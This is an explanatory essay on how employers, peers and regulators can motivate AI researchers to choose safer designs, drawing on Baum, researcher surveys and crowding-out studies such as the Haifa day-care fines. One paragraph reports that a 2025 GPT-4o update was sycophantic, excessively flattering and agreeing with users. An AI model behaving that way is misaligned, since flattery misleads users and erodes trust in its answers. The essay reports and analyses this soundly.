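# Motivating AI Researchers to Choose Safer and More Beneficial Designs

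## The design choice and the ways to influence it

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems decide what data to train on, how to structure a model, how much to test it and when to release it. Some options are safer or better for society than others, but the safer ones often take longer, cost more money or make the system less capable. A beneficial design is one that its makers choose because it is safer or better for society, even if it has such drawbacks. Technical AI safety researchers try to invent these designs. In a separate line of work, researchers draw on psychology, economics and the study of organisations to examine why AI researchers pick one design over another, and how employers, colleagues and governments can influence that choice.

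### Design A and design B

In a fictional example, a team at a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable general AI models, has finished design A and can ship it now. The team could instead spend three more weeks on design B, which scores slightly lower on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks that companies use to compare models) but is easier to inspect and test. The example is deliberately undramatic because nobody on the team wants to cause harm, nobody has found anything wrong with A, and three weeks is a short delay.

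Researchers have run into a much more extreme version of Design B's trade-off. Language models are neural networks, which consist of many simple units, or neurons, joined by connections whose strengths are the model's weights. Each neuron normally has so many connections that it is hard to trace how the model reaches an answer. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a team at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, trained models in which most of the weights had to be zero, so that each neuron kept only a few connections. The team then pruned the models to isolate the part responsible for each of several tasks, and found circuits that a person could follow. Sparser weights made the models easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models did better on both counts, which led OpenAI to suggest, in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, that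 it could build models that are both capable and interpretable. But the team had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, a very small size by commercial standards. A team member who introduced the paper online added that such models are extremely expensive to train and deploy, and that OpenAI will therefore probably never train frontier models directly in this way.

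At least three people have a say in the choice between A and B, and each has something different at stake. The researcher who knows B best would do most of the extra work, start the next project three weeks late, and put his or her name to a model with a weaker score. In return, the researcher would be able to explain the system's behaviour and perhaps earn some respect from colleagues who care about such things. The team lead is responsible for the schedule. A delay uses up goodwill with management and may hold up other teams, but the lead will also have to organise the repairs if A causes problems after release. The executive weighs the effect of the three weeks on revenue, and what rival companies might release in the meantime, against the risk of a scandal or a lawsuit. Most of the benefit of B goes to users and the public, who have no part in the decision, so the choice can go wrong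 even among well-meaning people.

Senior leaders hold the formal authority. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for severe risks, an internal group of leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The committee can also delay a major release until the company has resolved safety concerns, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments. A researcher who prefers B can therefore be overruled. But researchers have a good deal of influence earlier, over whether anyone develops B far enough to make it a real option and over what the lead and the executive hear about it.

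OpenAI faced a similar argument in April 2025, when it was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The evaluations looked good and the users who tried the model liked it, but some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. By OpenAI's own account, the company had to decide whether to hold the update back because of these subjective remarks alone, and it went ahead. The model turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users excessively. OpenAI withdrew the update and described the launch as "the wrong call". The launch process had included no specific test for sycophancy, so the testers had only their impression to set against favourable numbers. An advocate of B could easily end up in the same position, arguing against a measured benchmark gap when the value of being able to inspect a model is hard to state before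 something has gone wrong.

### A simple inequality

It helps to keep the different pressures on the researcher apart. The following inequality does so; it is only an illustration and comes from no published study. The researcher picks B when

m + n + r > c

where m is the researcher's personal concern for the safety and social effects of the system, n is the approval that he or she expects from peers for choosing B, r is any formal reward for B or penalty for A, and c is the cost of B in time, capability and career. All four terms compare B with A. So n is negative if colleagues regard the extra three weeks as a nuisance, and r is negative if the company pays a bonus for shipping early.

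Suppose that, in arbitrary units, m = 3, n = 1, r = 0 and c = 5. The left side is 4, which is less than 5, so the researcher lets A go ahead. A bonus worth 2 for models that pass an inspection test would raise the left side to 6 and lead the researcher to choose B. Two more units of approval from colleagues would have the same effect, as would better tools that lowered c from 5 to 3. Technical research is therefore relevant to the social question too, because each improvement in the trade-off between capability and interpretability reduces the motivation a researcher needs to choose B.

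If c were 12 instead of 5, all three changes together would still not be enough, because the left side would be 8 and the right side 10. A measure changes behaviour only among people who are already fairly close to the threshold. How many AI researchers are that close is an empirical question.

The inequality is a simplification. Conscience, approval and money have no common unit, so the numbers show only the direction of an effect. The team lead and the executive have their own values of m, n, r and c, and either may overrule a researcher who has picked B. The inequality also adds the terms as if changing one did not affect the others, and much of the research on motivation concerns cases where this assumption fails.

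### Baum's account of the social problem

Seth Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, distinguished the technical challenge of developing safe and beneficial AI designs from the social challenge of ensuring that people use them. Baum, who works on extreme risks at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, addressed the social challenge for all kinds of AI, from medical software and self-driving cars to a possible future superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent and capable than humans. He thought the field at that time focused mainly on making AI more capable, with little regard to social impacts. His analysis covers measures imposed from outside, researchers' reactions to those measures, and measures aimed directly at what researchers want.

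An extrinsic measure is a rule, reward or penalty that moves researchers toward beneficial designs whether or not they want them. Government regulations and institutional policies are common forms. Extrinsic measures can be constraints, which require or forbid certain designs, or incentives, which encourage or discourage a design but leave the choice open. In the example, a lab rule against releasing any model that has not passed an inspection test is a constraint, and it rules out A if A fails. A bonus for passing the test is an incentive and adds to r. Since the premise of extrinsic measures is that designers would otherwise choose something else, Baum points out that these measures generally need a way to ensure compliance and punish breaches.

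Companies and governments have introduced several extrinsic measures since he wrote. The news site The Decoder reported that, after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned to let problems with a model's behaviour block future launches. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's safety and security practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Such laws apply to the company, so their effect on a researcher choosing between A and B depends on how managers translate them into deadlines, tests and promotions.

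The effect of a measure also depends on how researchers react to it. Baum gives two examples from outside AI. Laws that require owners to clean up after their dogs are generally successful, even though the authorities rarely enforce them. On the other hand, some people believe that a constitutional amendment to ban flag burning would lead to more burnt flags, because burning one would become a protest against government repression of free speech. In the inequality, a measure that raises r can also change m and n. A weak penalty can have a large effect if it also raises m and n, but a measure backfires if it lowers them by more than it raises r. Suppose the bonus worth 2 offends the researcher, who had wanted to do the right thing unpaid, and m falls from 3 to 0. The left side is then 3, down from 4 before the bonus. Psychologists and economists call it crowding out when a reward or penalty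 weakens a motive that a person already had for the same act.

Neither example is strong evidence about AI. The flag-burning case is a prediction about a hypothetical amendment, and Baum reports it only as something that people sometimes believe. The dog laws concern an act with a very small c, since cleaning up takes a minute, and the neighbours can see who fails to do it. Choosing B has a much larger c because it takes three weeks of work and lowers the benchmark score. If the researcher didn't choose it, only a few colleagues would ever know that B had been possible.

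The third part covers what Baum calls dedicated intrinsic measures, which aim to make researchers themselves want beneficial designs. Researchers can cultivate social norms that favour such designs. Advocates can choose messengers whom AI developers respect, or frame the message so that beneficial AI becomes more appealing. Another possible measure is to stigmatize AI that is not beneficial. Norms and stigma work largely through n, and messengers and framing mostly through m. The line between intrinsic and extrinsic measures is blurred here, because a researcher who abandons A for fear of colleagues' contempt is responding to a penalty, even if no manager imposed it.

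Community values can also affect c. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, contrasted researchers who pursue AI for its intellectual merit with those who pursue it for the benefit of society. He wrote that intellectual merit wins grants and publications in top journals, while scientists and engineers often consider the broader impacts of research less important. A researcher with that background may feel B's lower score as a professional failing, apart from any effect on a bonus, and in that case part of c comes from what the community admires. Baum concluded that changing the norm for many researchers together will often be more effective than persuading them one at a time. The whole approach depends on an assumption he stated, that researchers who try to benefit society tend to succeed. This is plausible but not guaranteed.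 If the team builds B but never carries out the inspections that B makes easier, the researcher's good intentions have achieved little.

### How far the claim for intrinsic measures goes

Baum's 2017 paper argues mainly that intrinsic measures are at least as important as extrinsic ones, which earlier research had concentrated on. In support, Baum observes that intrinsic factors can determine whether an extrinsic measure succeeds. This point is narrower than his main claim, and his examples support it better. The dog laws suggest that a law can work with little enforcement when people are willing to comply, but we can't tell from them whether the same willingness would have kept the streets clean without a law.

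Another argument for the broader claim is that a regulator or an executive can reward only what somebody can check, and the researcher usually knows far more about the two designs than the person checking. The safety of a system may depend on dozens of small decisions that no rule mentions, and getting those right depends mostly on the researcher wanting to. However, a firm constraint can settle the choice even for a researcher with no personal concern, provided that somebody enforces it. And when c is very large, as competition between labs can make it for an executive, an appeal to conscience is unlikely to be enough.

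Prior research on promoting beneficial AI was scarce, so Baum could not settle the question with data on AI researchers and argued mainly by analogy with better-studied subjects, such as environmental protection. The analogy is reasonable up to a point, because a household that saves energy and a researcher who picks B both give up something of their own for a public benefit. But households make small, repeated choices at home, largely on their own account, while AI researchers at a frontier lab are specialists whose employer has a financial stake in their decisions. It is safer to treat the claim about intrinsic measures as a hypothesis than as an established comparison.

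Research on AI developers has since begun. *Exploring the Impact of Rewards on Developers' Proactive AI Accountability Behavior* (2024) examines how organisations could use rewards instead of sanctions to encourage developers to take accountability voluntarily. It draws on the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, which holds that activities become more intrinsically motivating when they increase a person's sense of competence, autonomy and relatedness to others. Deci and Ryan define intrinsic motivation more strictly than Baum does, as doing something because it is enjoyable in itself. They count doing it for any separate outcome as extrinsic. A researcher who picks B to protect the public, but finds the three extra weeks tedious, is therefore intrinsically motivated in Baum's sense but not in theirs, so a finding about people who enjoy a task may not hold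 for people who do it out of concern for others.

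## What AI researchers value and whom they hold responsible

### Intellectual merit and social benefit

Deci and Ryan's distinction between enjoying a task and caring about its results also helps separate two attitudes among AI researchers. In his 2018 paper, Baum wanted AI experts to stop arguing over whether near-term or long-term AI deserves attention. He thought the more important division was between "intellectualists," who build AI for its intellectual merit, and "societalists," who build it to benefit society. People in either group can be interested in present-day systems or in far more advanced ones.

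Baum added that a societalist can still do intellectually ambitious work. Similarly, an intellectualist might choose design B over design A out of curiosity, because making a neural network traceable, as the OpenAI team tried to do with its sparse models, is a hard scientific problem. The same person would have less reason to spend three weeks on routine inspection and documentation.

Baum regarded the intellectualist attitude as the traditional norm of computer science. He traced it to how scientists and engineers in general see their profession, since many of them consider ethical questions to be outside their field. He quoted the historian Steven Shapin, who wrote that they "accept radical restrictions on having consequential opinions about what ought to be done". The United States National Science Foundation scores funding proposals separately for intellectual merit and broader impacts.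 AI researchers with this background see their role as advancing the technology and think that its social consequences are someone else's job, if anyone's. Baum also cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had urged the field to give up the norm of "building pure intelligence for its own sake" and to make concern for consequences part of how its members define their work.

Baum based this description on reading the two sides' writing, observing them and talking to them. He did not count how many researchers held each view, and he acknowledged that many already paid attention to social issues.

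### What influential papers emphasise

A study of published papers supports his account of the older norm. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, analysed the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They went through over 3,500 sentences from the papers' main framing sections and noted every quality presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalization (how well a method works beyond the data it learned from) in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Of the 100 papers, 68 mentioned no societal need for the work, and only 4 made a rigorous case for one. One paper discussed possible negative effects, another mentioned the possibility, and the other 98 did neither.

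Different readers might label some sentences differently. When two annotators worked on the same paper, they agreed 87% of the time about which values it contained, but agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance. Such disagreements are unlikely to matter for a contrast as large as 96% against zero. The choice of papers is a bigger limitation. The team deliberately picked influential ones, so the percentages don't describe the average paper. All of the papers also appeared before 2020, when NeurIPS first required authors to submit statements about the impact of their work.

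The results are also weak evidence of what the authors privately cared about. Researchers write conference papers to win over reviewers, so Birhane and colleagues treat the text as evidence of what authors think their community values. In the inequality from the previous section, that is closer to n, the approval a researcher expects from peers, than to m, the researcher's own concern. A researcher who worries about bias but expects reviewers to look for accuracy will write about accuracy, even if that expectation is wrong.

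### What researchers tell surveys

Researchers from the same two conferences expressed quite different views when surveyed. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues wrote to 3,030 researchers who had published there, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey in September and October 2019. Of the respondents, 68% wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority, compared with 49% in a similar survey in 2016.

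Some or all of that increase may be due to a change in wording. The 2016 questionnaire defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than improving capabilities. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues described it as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Most customers would pay for those qualities. A researcher could want much more safety research under the 2019 definition and still be unwilling to accept a lower benchmark score for it.

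In the same survey, 59% agreed that research institutions should discuss the ethical implications of machine learning work before publishing it, though most of these agreed only "somewhat". Opinions were much firmer on lethal autonomous weapons, with 58% strongly opposed to other researchers working on them and 31% saying they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation decided to do so. Only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. The answers about resigning were predictions about a hypothetical case, however, and an autonomous weapon is a far more obvious moral problem than a design that is merely hard to inspect. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to be academics, and the sample may under-represent researchers who work on products.

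*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, March 2026) reports a much larger and more recent survey, although its data are from June and July 2024, more than two years ago. The team, at University College London, invited 99,516 people who had posted AI-related papers to an online repository since 2020, and analysed 4,260 responses. The response rate was 7.6%, and 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The team expects that people interested in such questions were more likely to reply.

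These researchers were more optimistic than the public. 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or equaled its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics, the figures were 57% and 28%. Both groups picked the same three leading harms from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is rough because one sample was global and the other British, but O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences between their British respondents and the rest on the major issues.

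### The 3% figure

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 replies into 51 categories, assigning each reply to up to three. The largest categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or human extinction, accounted for 3.4%.

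The other 97% may also be concerned about extreme risks, since the question asks for only one worry and doesn't measure how strong the others are. A researcher who thinks there is a serious chance of losing control of AI, but who sees misinformation every day, may well write "misinformation". The replies were spread over so many categories that even the most common worry made up only about a tenth of them. Related concerns were also counted separately: alignment and control (whether AI follows human values and stays under human control) had 4.0%, unspecified fears about safety 1.6%, and human disempowerment 1.0%. Together with existential risk, these add up to 10%, or somewhat less if some replies were counted in two of these categories.

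Researchers express more concern when questions have fixed answers. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, 40.9% fell into a group that saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% gave priority to designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% to directly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with abilities as broad as a human's. This is closer to the choice between A and B because respondents had to put one goal ahead of another. But the options were abstract, and choosing between them had no practical consequences, such as a missed deadline.

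The low figure still shows that, in mid-2024, extinction was not the first worry that most published AI researchers thought of when asked. An employer or advocate who talks only about extinction when urging them to choose safer designs will address the main concern of few of them. Misinformation, bias, privacy and opaque models would each be the main concern of at least as many.

Worry about extreme risks doesn't necessarily go with a wish to slow down, either. Among the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable. Those who agreed named existential risk or alignment more often than those who disagreed (5% against 1%), but they were also much more likely to think that AI should advance as quickly as possible. This difference between groups doesn't prove that the same individuals held both opinions, but it suggests that inferring someone's preferred design from their fears is risky.

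### Whom practitioners hold responsible

Almost a quarter of the replies to the open question concerned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, which are all things users do. Yet two thirds of the respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should answer for their real-world impacts. O'Donovan and colleagues had not expected so much agreement. They see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for research and society for the uses of technology, but also evidence that researchers do not regard the technology as morally neutral. Respondents may have agreed partly because "the people who create AI systems" is a broad phrase, and a university researcher can agree with the statement while thinking of somebody at a large company.

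Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 AI developers in Australia, seven each from universities, the public sector and private firms. All of them considered ethics a critical part of their work. One was confident that the company's ethical motto drove its operations, but could not remember the motto. The participants saw responsibility for ethics as widely shared, because legislators, employers and clients set the limits on their work, and outcomes after release depended on users and on systems that keep learning.

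The participants held themselves partly responsible because of their expertise. Clients and executives decided what a system should achieve but often could not follow how it worked. One practitioner described this as someone "telling you what to do, not how to do it". Practitioners therefore had considerable freedom to choose a safer design, but practical pressures often limited that freedom. Another participant had only an afternoon for a task, did not want to spend a week on it, and just needed to make the system a bit better. The decision not to spend more time on the design apparently never reached a manager.

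Other developers went further in passing responsibility to users. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), a study of industry practice, found that developers left the main responsibility with the user, however responsibly they themselves behaved. They thought of harm mainly as physical, and the possibility of causing it personally motivated them to act responsibly, but they ignored the social, emotional and systemic effects of AI. If this holds more widely, a researcher may feel responsible for a car that could hit a pedestrian but not for a chatbot that flatters its users.

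The way engineers build software encourages them to see responsibility as someone else's. They usually divide a large program into modules, self-contained parts that different people can write and reuse. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the researchers David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus explain that the user of a module needs to know how to operate it but not how it works. This makes large systems manageable, but the person who writes a module may not know where the training data came from or what the finished product will do, which makes it harder to feel responsible for either.

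For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought that someone outside their immediate team should deal with it. Their reasons varied with their place in the supply chain. An academic who had developed a general method for optimising models saw nothing to worry about beyond the ways people can abuse any machine learning. Another participant compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer has used the pipe for gun barrels. An engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation did not take full responsibility for the framework he had used, and expected the next engineer to know about bias. He thought the client who deployed the service was ultimately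 responsible.

The harms were easier to see closer to the finished product. A technical lead at a firm that made virtual-reality software for defence clients worried about flaws that would make the company look bad, and the firm vetted its customers. But he was glad that program managers worked between the engineers and the users, because this let him "turn a blind eye" to some of the social aspects. Widder and Nafus do not think such people were making excuses. The translation engineer seemed to be stating facts about how the work was organised, and participants could discuss harm well once they stepped outside their role as engineers.

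If that is right, a company could influence the choice between designs without making anyone care more. In the earlier inequality, let m now be the researcher's concern multiplied by the share of responsibility he or she accepts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a researcher has a concern of 6 and accepts half of the responsibility, so m is 3. With 1 unit of approval from colleagues, the left side is 4, which is less than the cost of 5, and the researcher chooses design A. If the same researcher accepted all of the responsibility, the left side would be 7 and he or she would choose design B.

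It is unclear how far the findings from these interviews apply to frontier labs. Neither set of interviews used a random sample, and Widder and Nafus focused mainly on engineers who work at a distance from the final user. A frontier lab that trains a model and releases it in its own product has fewer outsiders to blame. But it still divides the work internally, and the people who train a model can leave its problems to those who test it or adapt it for release. *No One to Blame* (2026), a framework of the conditions that defeat accountability for AI, includes this case, in which several roles, teams or levels of management share responsibility so that no single person is answerable. The framework cites Widder and Nafus among its sources for this point, so it is not independent confirmation.

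### From stated values to design choices

None of these studies observed people choosing between designs. The surveys recorded opinions, the interviews recorded people's accounts of their own work, and the analysis of papers covered how authors presented finished research. In a survey, a researcher can say safety should get higher priority without giving up three weeks or a better benchmark score. Another may sincerely prefer design B but let design A go ahead, assuming the testing team will catch any problem with it.

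O'Donovan and colleagues began with the hypothesis that AI researchers can influence the direction of the technology, but they accept that private capital and national security may matter more. They call for research on how researchers' values and priorities affect the resulting systems. Such research would have to follow teams as they make decisions and record which designs they considered, who argued for the safer one, what the team would have given up by choosing it, and who made the final choice.

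## Rewards, penalties and what they do to existing motives

A company that wants its teams to choose design B more often can pay them to choose it or penalise them for choosing design A. Either measure raises r, the formal reward in the inequality m + n + r > c, but it may also change m, the researcher's own concern, and n, the approval of colleagues. The total can rise by more than the reward, stay the same or fall. Psychologists and economists have argued for half a century about how often it falls.

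### Deci's puzzles and self-determination theory

The argument goes back to an experiment Edward Deci published in 1971, which Sugden (2023) summarises in *Self-realisation and usefulness*. College students came to three sessions on separate days, where they could solve interesting puzzles or read popular magazines. In the second session, Deci offered some of them money for solving puzzles. In the third, he offered no money, and the students who had been offered it earlier spent less time on the puzzles than the rest. Deci was therefore measuring what students chose to do after the money stopped, not how well they worked while it was available.

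The experiment was based on the idea that people partly infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. A student who was paid to solve puzzles may conclude that they did it for the money, and so rate the puzzles as less interesting.

Self-determination theory, which Deci and Ryan developed later, explains the result through two of its three psychological needs, competence and autonomy (the feeling of acting by choice). If a researcher takes a bonus as information, a sign that the work on B was good, it strengthens the sense of competence and the motive to do such work again. If the same researcher takes it as control, a way for a manager to steer the team, it weakens the sense of autonomy and the motive. According to Sugden, Deci and Ryan cite evidence that opportunities for choice have positive effects of this kind and that threats, surveillance, evaluations, competition and deadlines have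 negative ones; a team at a frontier lab can easily face all five in one week.

The theory also allows for people coming to accept a goal that others have set. Someone may document a model only to get a bonus, to avoid feeling guilty, or because they agree that documentation protects users. When acceptance is most complete, the goal also fits the person's other values. Deci and Ryan call all of these motives extrinsic, but they regard the later ones as closer to free choice. On this view, a company should want researchers to move from working for the bonus to agreeing with the goal, and a reward that feels like pressure makes that harder.

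### The dispute over the size of the effect

*A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999), by Deci, Ryan and Richard Koestner, combined 128 studies. Rewards for simply working on a task reduced people's later willingness to continue by choice by 0.40 standard deviations, a unit based on how much individuals differ from one another. Rewards for finishing the task reduced it by 0.36, and rewards for doing the task well by 0.28. If the scores follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.40 means that about 65% of unrewarded people persisted more than the average rewarded person. The first two kinds of reward lowered people's ratings of how interesting the task was by only 0.15 and 0.17. Positive feedback made people more willing to continue.

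Judy Cameron and David Pierce had concluded instead, in a 1994 meta-analysis, that the negative effects were limited and easy to prevent in practice. Critics accused them of asking the wrong questions and leaving out important experiments and variables. Cameron and Pierce replied that they had included every relevant study. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, called the 1994 analysis seriously flawed and its conclusions incorrect. In the same year, Cameron, Banko and Pierce, in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, called such pervasive effects a myth. They found that rewards reduced motivation mainly when the task was interesting and the reward was tangible, promised in advance and only loosely tied to performance. Rewards for dull tasks increased motivation.

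Both sides accept that praise tends to help and that a promised payment can reduce interest in a task people already enjoy. They disagree about how far these findings generalise. The difference between dull and interesting tasks matters for design B, because its three extra weeks include both research and routine documentation. On this evidence, a lab is less likely to reduce researchers' interest by paying for the documentation than by paying for the research.

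Employers care more about the work people produce than about how long they play with a puzzle afterwards. *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) examined performance in 183 samples with 212,468 people from schools, workplaces and physical activities such as sport. Intrinsic motivation had a correlation of 0.26 with performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The paper also compared intrinsic motivation with financial incentives, using figures for incentives from an earlier meta-analysis. Incentives predicted the quantity of work better, with a standardised coefficient of 0.33 against 0.24 for intrinsic motivation. For quality, intrinsic motivation had a coefficient of 0.35 and incentives only 0.06.

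Safe design resembles the quality tasks more than the quantity tasks, so the figure of 0.06 is discouraging for anyone hoping to make designs safer with bonuses. However, these are correlations, and people may enjoy a task because they are good at it. The correlations were also higher when participants rated their own performance.

In the same data, people who received incentives reported very slightly higher intrinsic motivation than people who did not (a correlation of 0.06), which gives little support to the idea that rewards generally destroy motivation. The type of incentive mattered more. Intrinsic motivation predicted performance less well when the incentive depended directly on performance (0.30) than when the link was indirect (0.45). Cerasoli and colleagues interpret this as a form of crowding out, but the 0.45 figure comes from only eight samples, and the plausible ranges for the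 two figures overlap widely.

### Fines for late parents

The best-known field evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied late pick-ups by parents at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents had not arrived. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began to fine parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving ten or more minutes late. The other four introduced no fine. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour at the time.

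Before the fine, the six centres averaged 8 late pickups each per week. While the fine applied, from week 5 to week 16, they averaged about 16. The centres then dropped the fine without explanation, and in the last four weeks they averaged nearly 19. In the four centres without a fine, the average fell gradually from 10 to about 8 over the whole period.

One explanation is that parents had felt a duty to the teachers, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. In terms of the inequality, with punctuality in place of design B, m fell by more than r rose. But Gneezy and Rustichini also proposed an explanation in which the parents' sense of duty does not change. The contract did not specify what would happen to parents who were often late, so they could imagine something serious, such as the centre refusing to keep the child. Parents could infer from the fine that 10 shekels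 was the worst they had to fear. In that case r fell, because a small, known penalty had replaced a vague and possibly larger one. Both explanations are consistent with parents not becoming punctual again when the fine ended, so the most famous example of crowding out may not be a case of crowding out.

Suppose an AI company announces that a team will lose 2% of its annual bonus if it releases a model without a full inspection. Some researchers may stop thinking of the inspection as something they owe to users. Others, who had assumed that skipping it could get them fired, now know that the penalty is only 2% of their bonus.

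In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment with data on individual families, again using ten centres and a 10-shekel fine. Late pickups again increased in the six centres that charged the fine, and increased further after it ended. The increase was larger among families who had often been late before the fine. These parents presumably did not have the strongest sense of duty, so a weakened sense of duty is a less convincing explanation. However, they may also have been the ones who found punctuality hardest.

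By contrast, late pickups fell after Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris, introduced fines at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that the monthly average went from about 159 in 2012 to 96 in 2013, a drop of almost 40%. Parents had helped to design the scheme in a working group. The town justified it by the trouble that lateness caused the staff, not by the financial cost of lateness. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child in extreme cases.

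Asnières had no control group and all these features were introduced together, so nobody can tell which of them worked. Only about 0.6% of pickups had been late beforehand. Still, the comparison with Haifa suggests that, as a simple precaution, a lab could involve researchers in writing a penalty, explain whom it protects, and make clear that repeated breaches have consequences beyond the fine.

### Enjoyment and concern for others

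Most researchers who choose B for the sake of users are not doing it for fun. Sugden, an economist, argues that self-determination theory does not properly account for such people. He describes a colleague who helps him install some software. The colleague does this because Sugden needs help, not because he finds the task interesting, gets a reward or is pursuing some ideal of himself. Sugden also quotes the writer Primo Levi on an Italian bricklayer at Auschwitz who hated the Germans but built their walls "straight and solid" out of professional dignity. In both cases, Sugden says, the person adopts the purpose of the activity as a motive. He considers this a kind of intrinsic motivation that Deci and Ryan's definition leaves out.

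The objection matters for safety work. An engineer may inspect a model carefully simply because the purpose of an inspection is to find flaws, and we cannot learn from Deci's puzzle experiments whether a bonus would weaken that motive. Sugden himself accepts that people need competence, relatedness and control over their own work, so his criticism leaves much of the theory's practical advice intact.

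Some evidence does concern duty. Deschamps and Pénin review a study by Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, who asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site near their homes. About half said yes, but only a quarter did when the question included financial compensation. These were survey answers, and the offer of money may also have suggested that the site was dangerous. In studies of blood donation that Deschamps and Pénin cite, moderate payments reduced the amount of blood students offered, while larger payments increased it again.

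Baum's 2017 paper also cited experiments by Kathleen Vohs and colleagues (2006), who reported that subtle reminders of money made people less helpful. That finding has replicated poorly, so it is not a good reason to avoid bonuses for fear that merely mentioning them might do damage. In 2014 the Many Labs project, which repeated 13 psychology experiments in 36 samples, found no effect for a related money reminder, and later preregistered studies mostly found effects close to zero.

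### Bonuses for people who already have a salary

There is a strong case that crowding out is rare at work. AI researchers already receive a salary, so a bonus doesn't turn a favour into a transaction the way paying a blood donor does. Deci's method measures what people do after the money stops, but employers can keep paying. Cerasoli and colleagues found that intrinsic motivation still predicted performance when incentives were present, if anything slightly better than without them (0.36 against 0.27). Large rewards can also outweigh whatever motivation they destroy. Deschamps and Pénin describe another field experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, in which small payments reduced the effort of children collecting donations for charity and only higher pay increased it.

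Performance pay can work in ordinary firms. The economist Edward Lazear (2000) studied Safelite, an American company that replaced car windscreens, when it switched from hourly wages to pay per windscreen. Output per worker rose by 44%, and roughly half of the increase came from the same people working faster. But windscreens are easy to count, and nobody has a comparable count of the hidden flaws that a researcher avoided by choosing B.

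This example, again with invented numbers, shows what would have to be true for a bonus to backfire. A researcher with m = 5, n = 1 and c = 5 currently chooses B without any reward.

| Situation | m | n | r | m + n + r | Choice when c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | B |
| Small bonus, concern unchanged | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 | B |
| Small bonus, concern falls by 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | A |
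| Large bonus, concern falls by 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | B |
| Bonus withdrawn, concern does not recover | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | A |

The small bonus reduces overall motivation because it adds 1 unit and removes 3. The large bonus works, but the company must then keep paying it. Salaries at frontier labs are high, so a bonus there may have to be very large before researchers see it as more than a token.

Crowding out can matter even in the fourth row. Underhill (2019), in *Money That Costs Too Much*, points out that legal scholars tend to use the term "crowding out" only when an incentive backfires completely. An incentive can improve the behaviour it targets and still reduce the quality of the work, or weaken other behaviour that depends on the same motive. The researcher in the fourth row chooses B, but with m at 2 may take less care over decisions the bonus does not cover. Underhill also lists possible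 benefits, such as making behaviour more predictable and displacing bad motives, and rejects a general rule against incentives that might crowd out motivation. She notes that there are few field studies of specific legal policies. Atiq, in *Why Motives Matter*, takes the stricter moral view that losing a motive such as civic duty is often regrettable in itself, even if people behave better as a result.

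### Measured capability and unmeasured safety

A reward can also do harm without changing anyone's motives. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed this in 1991 with a model of workers who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores have a reason to neglect whatever the tests leave out.

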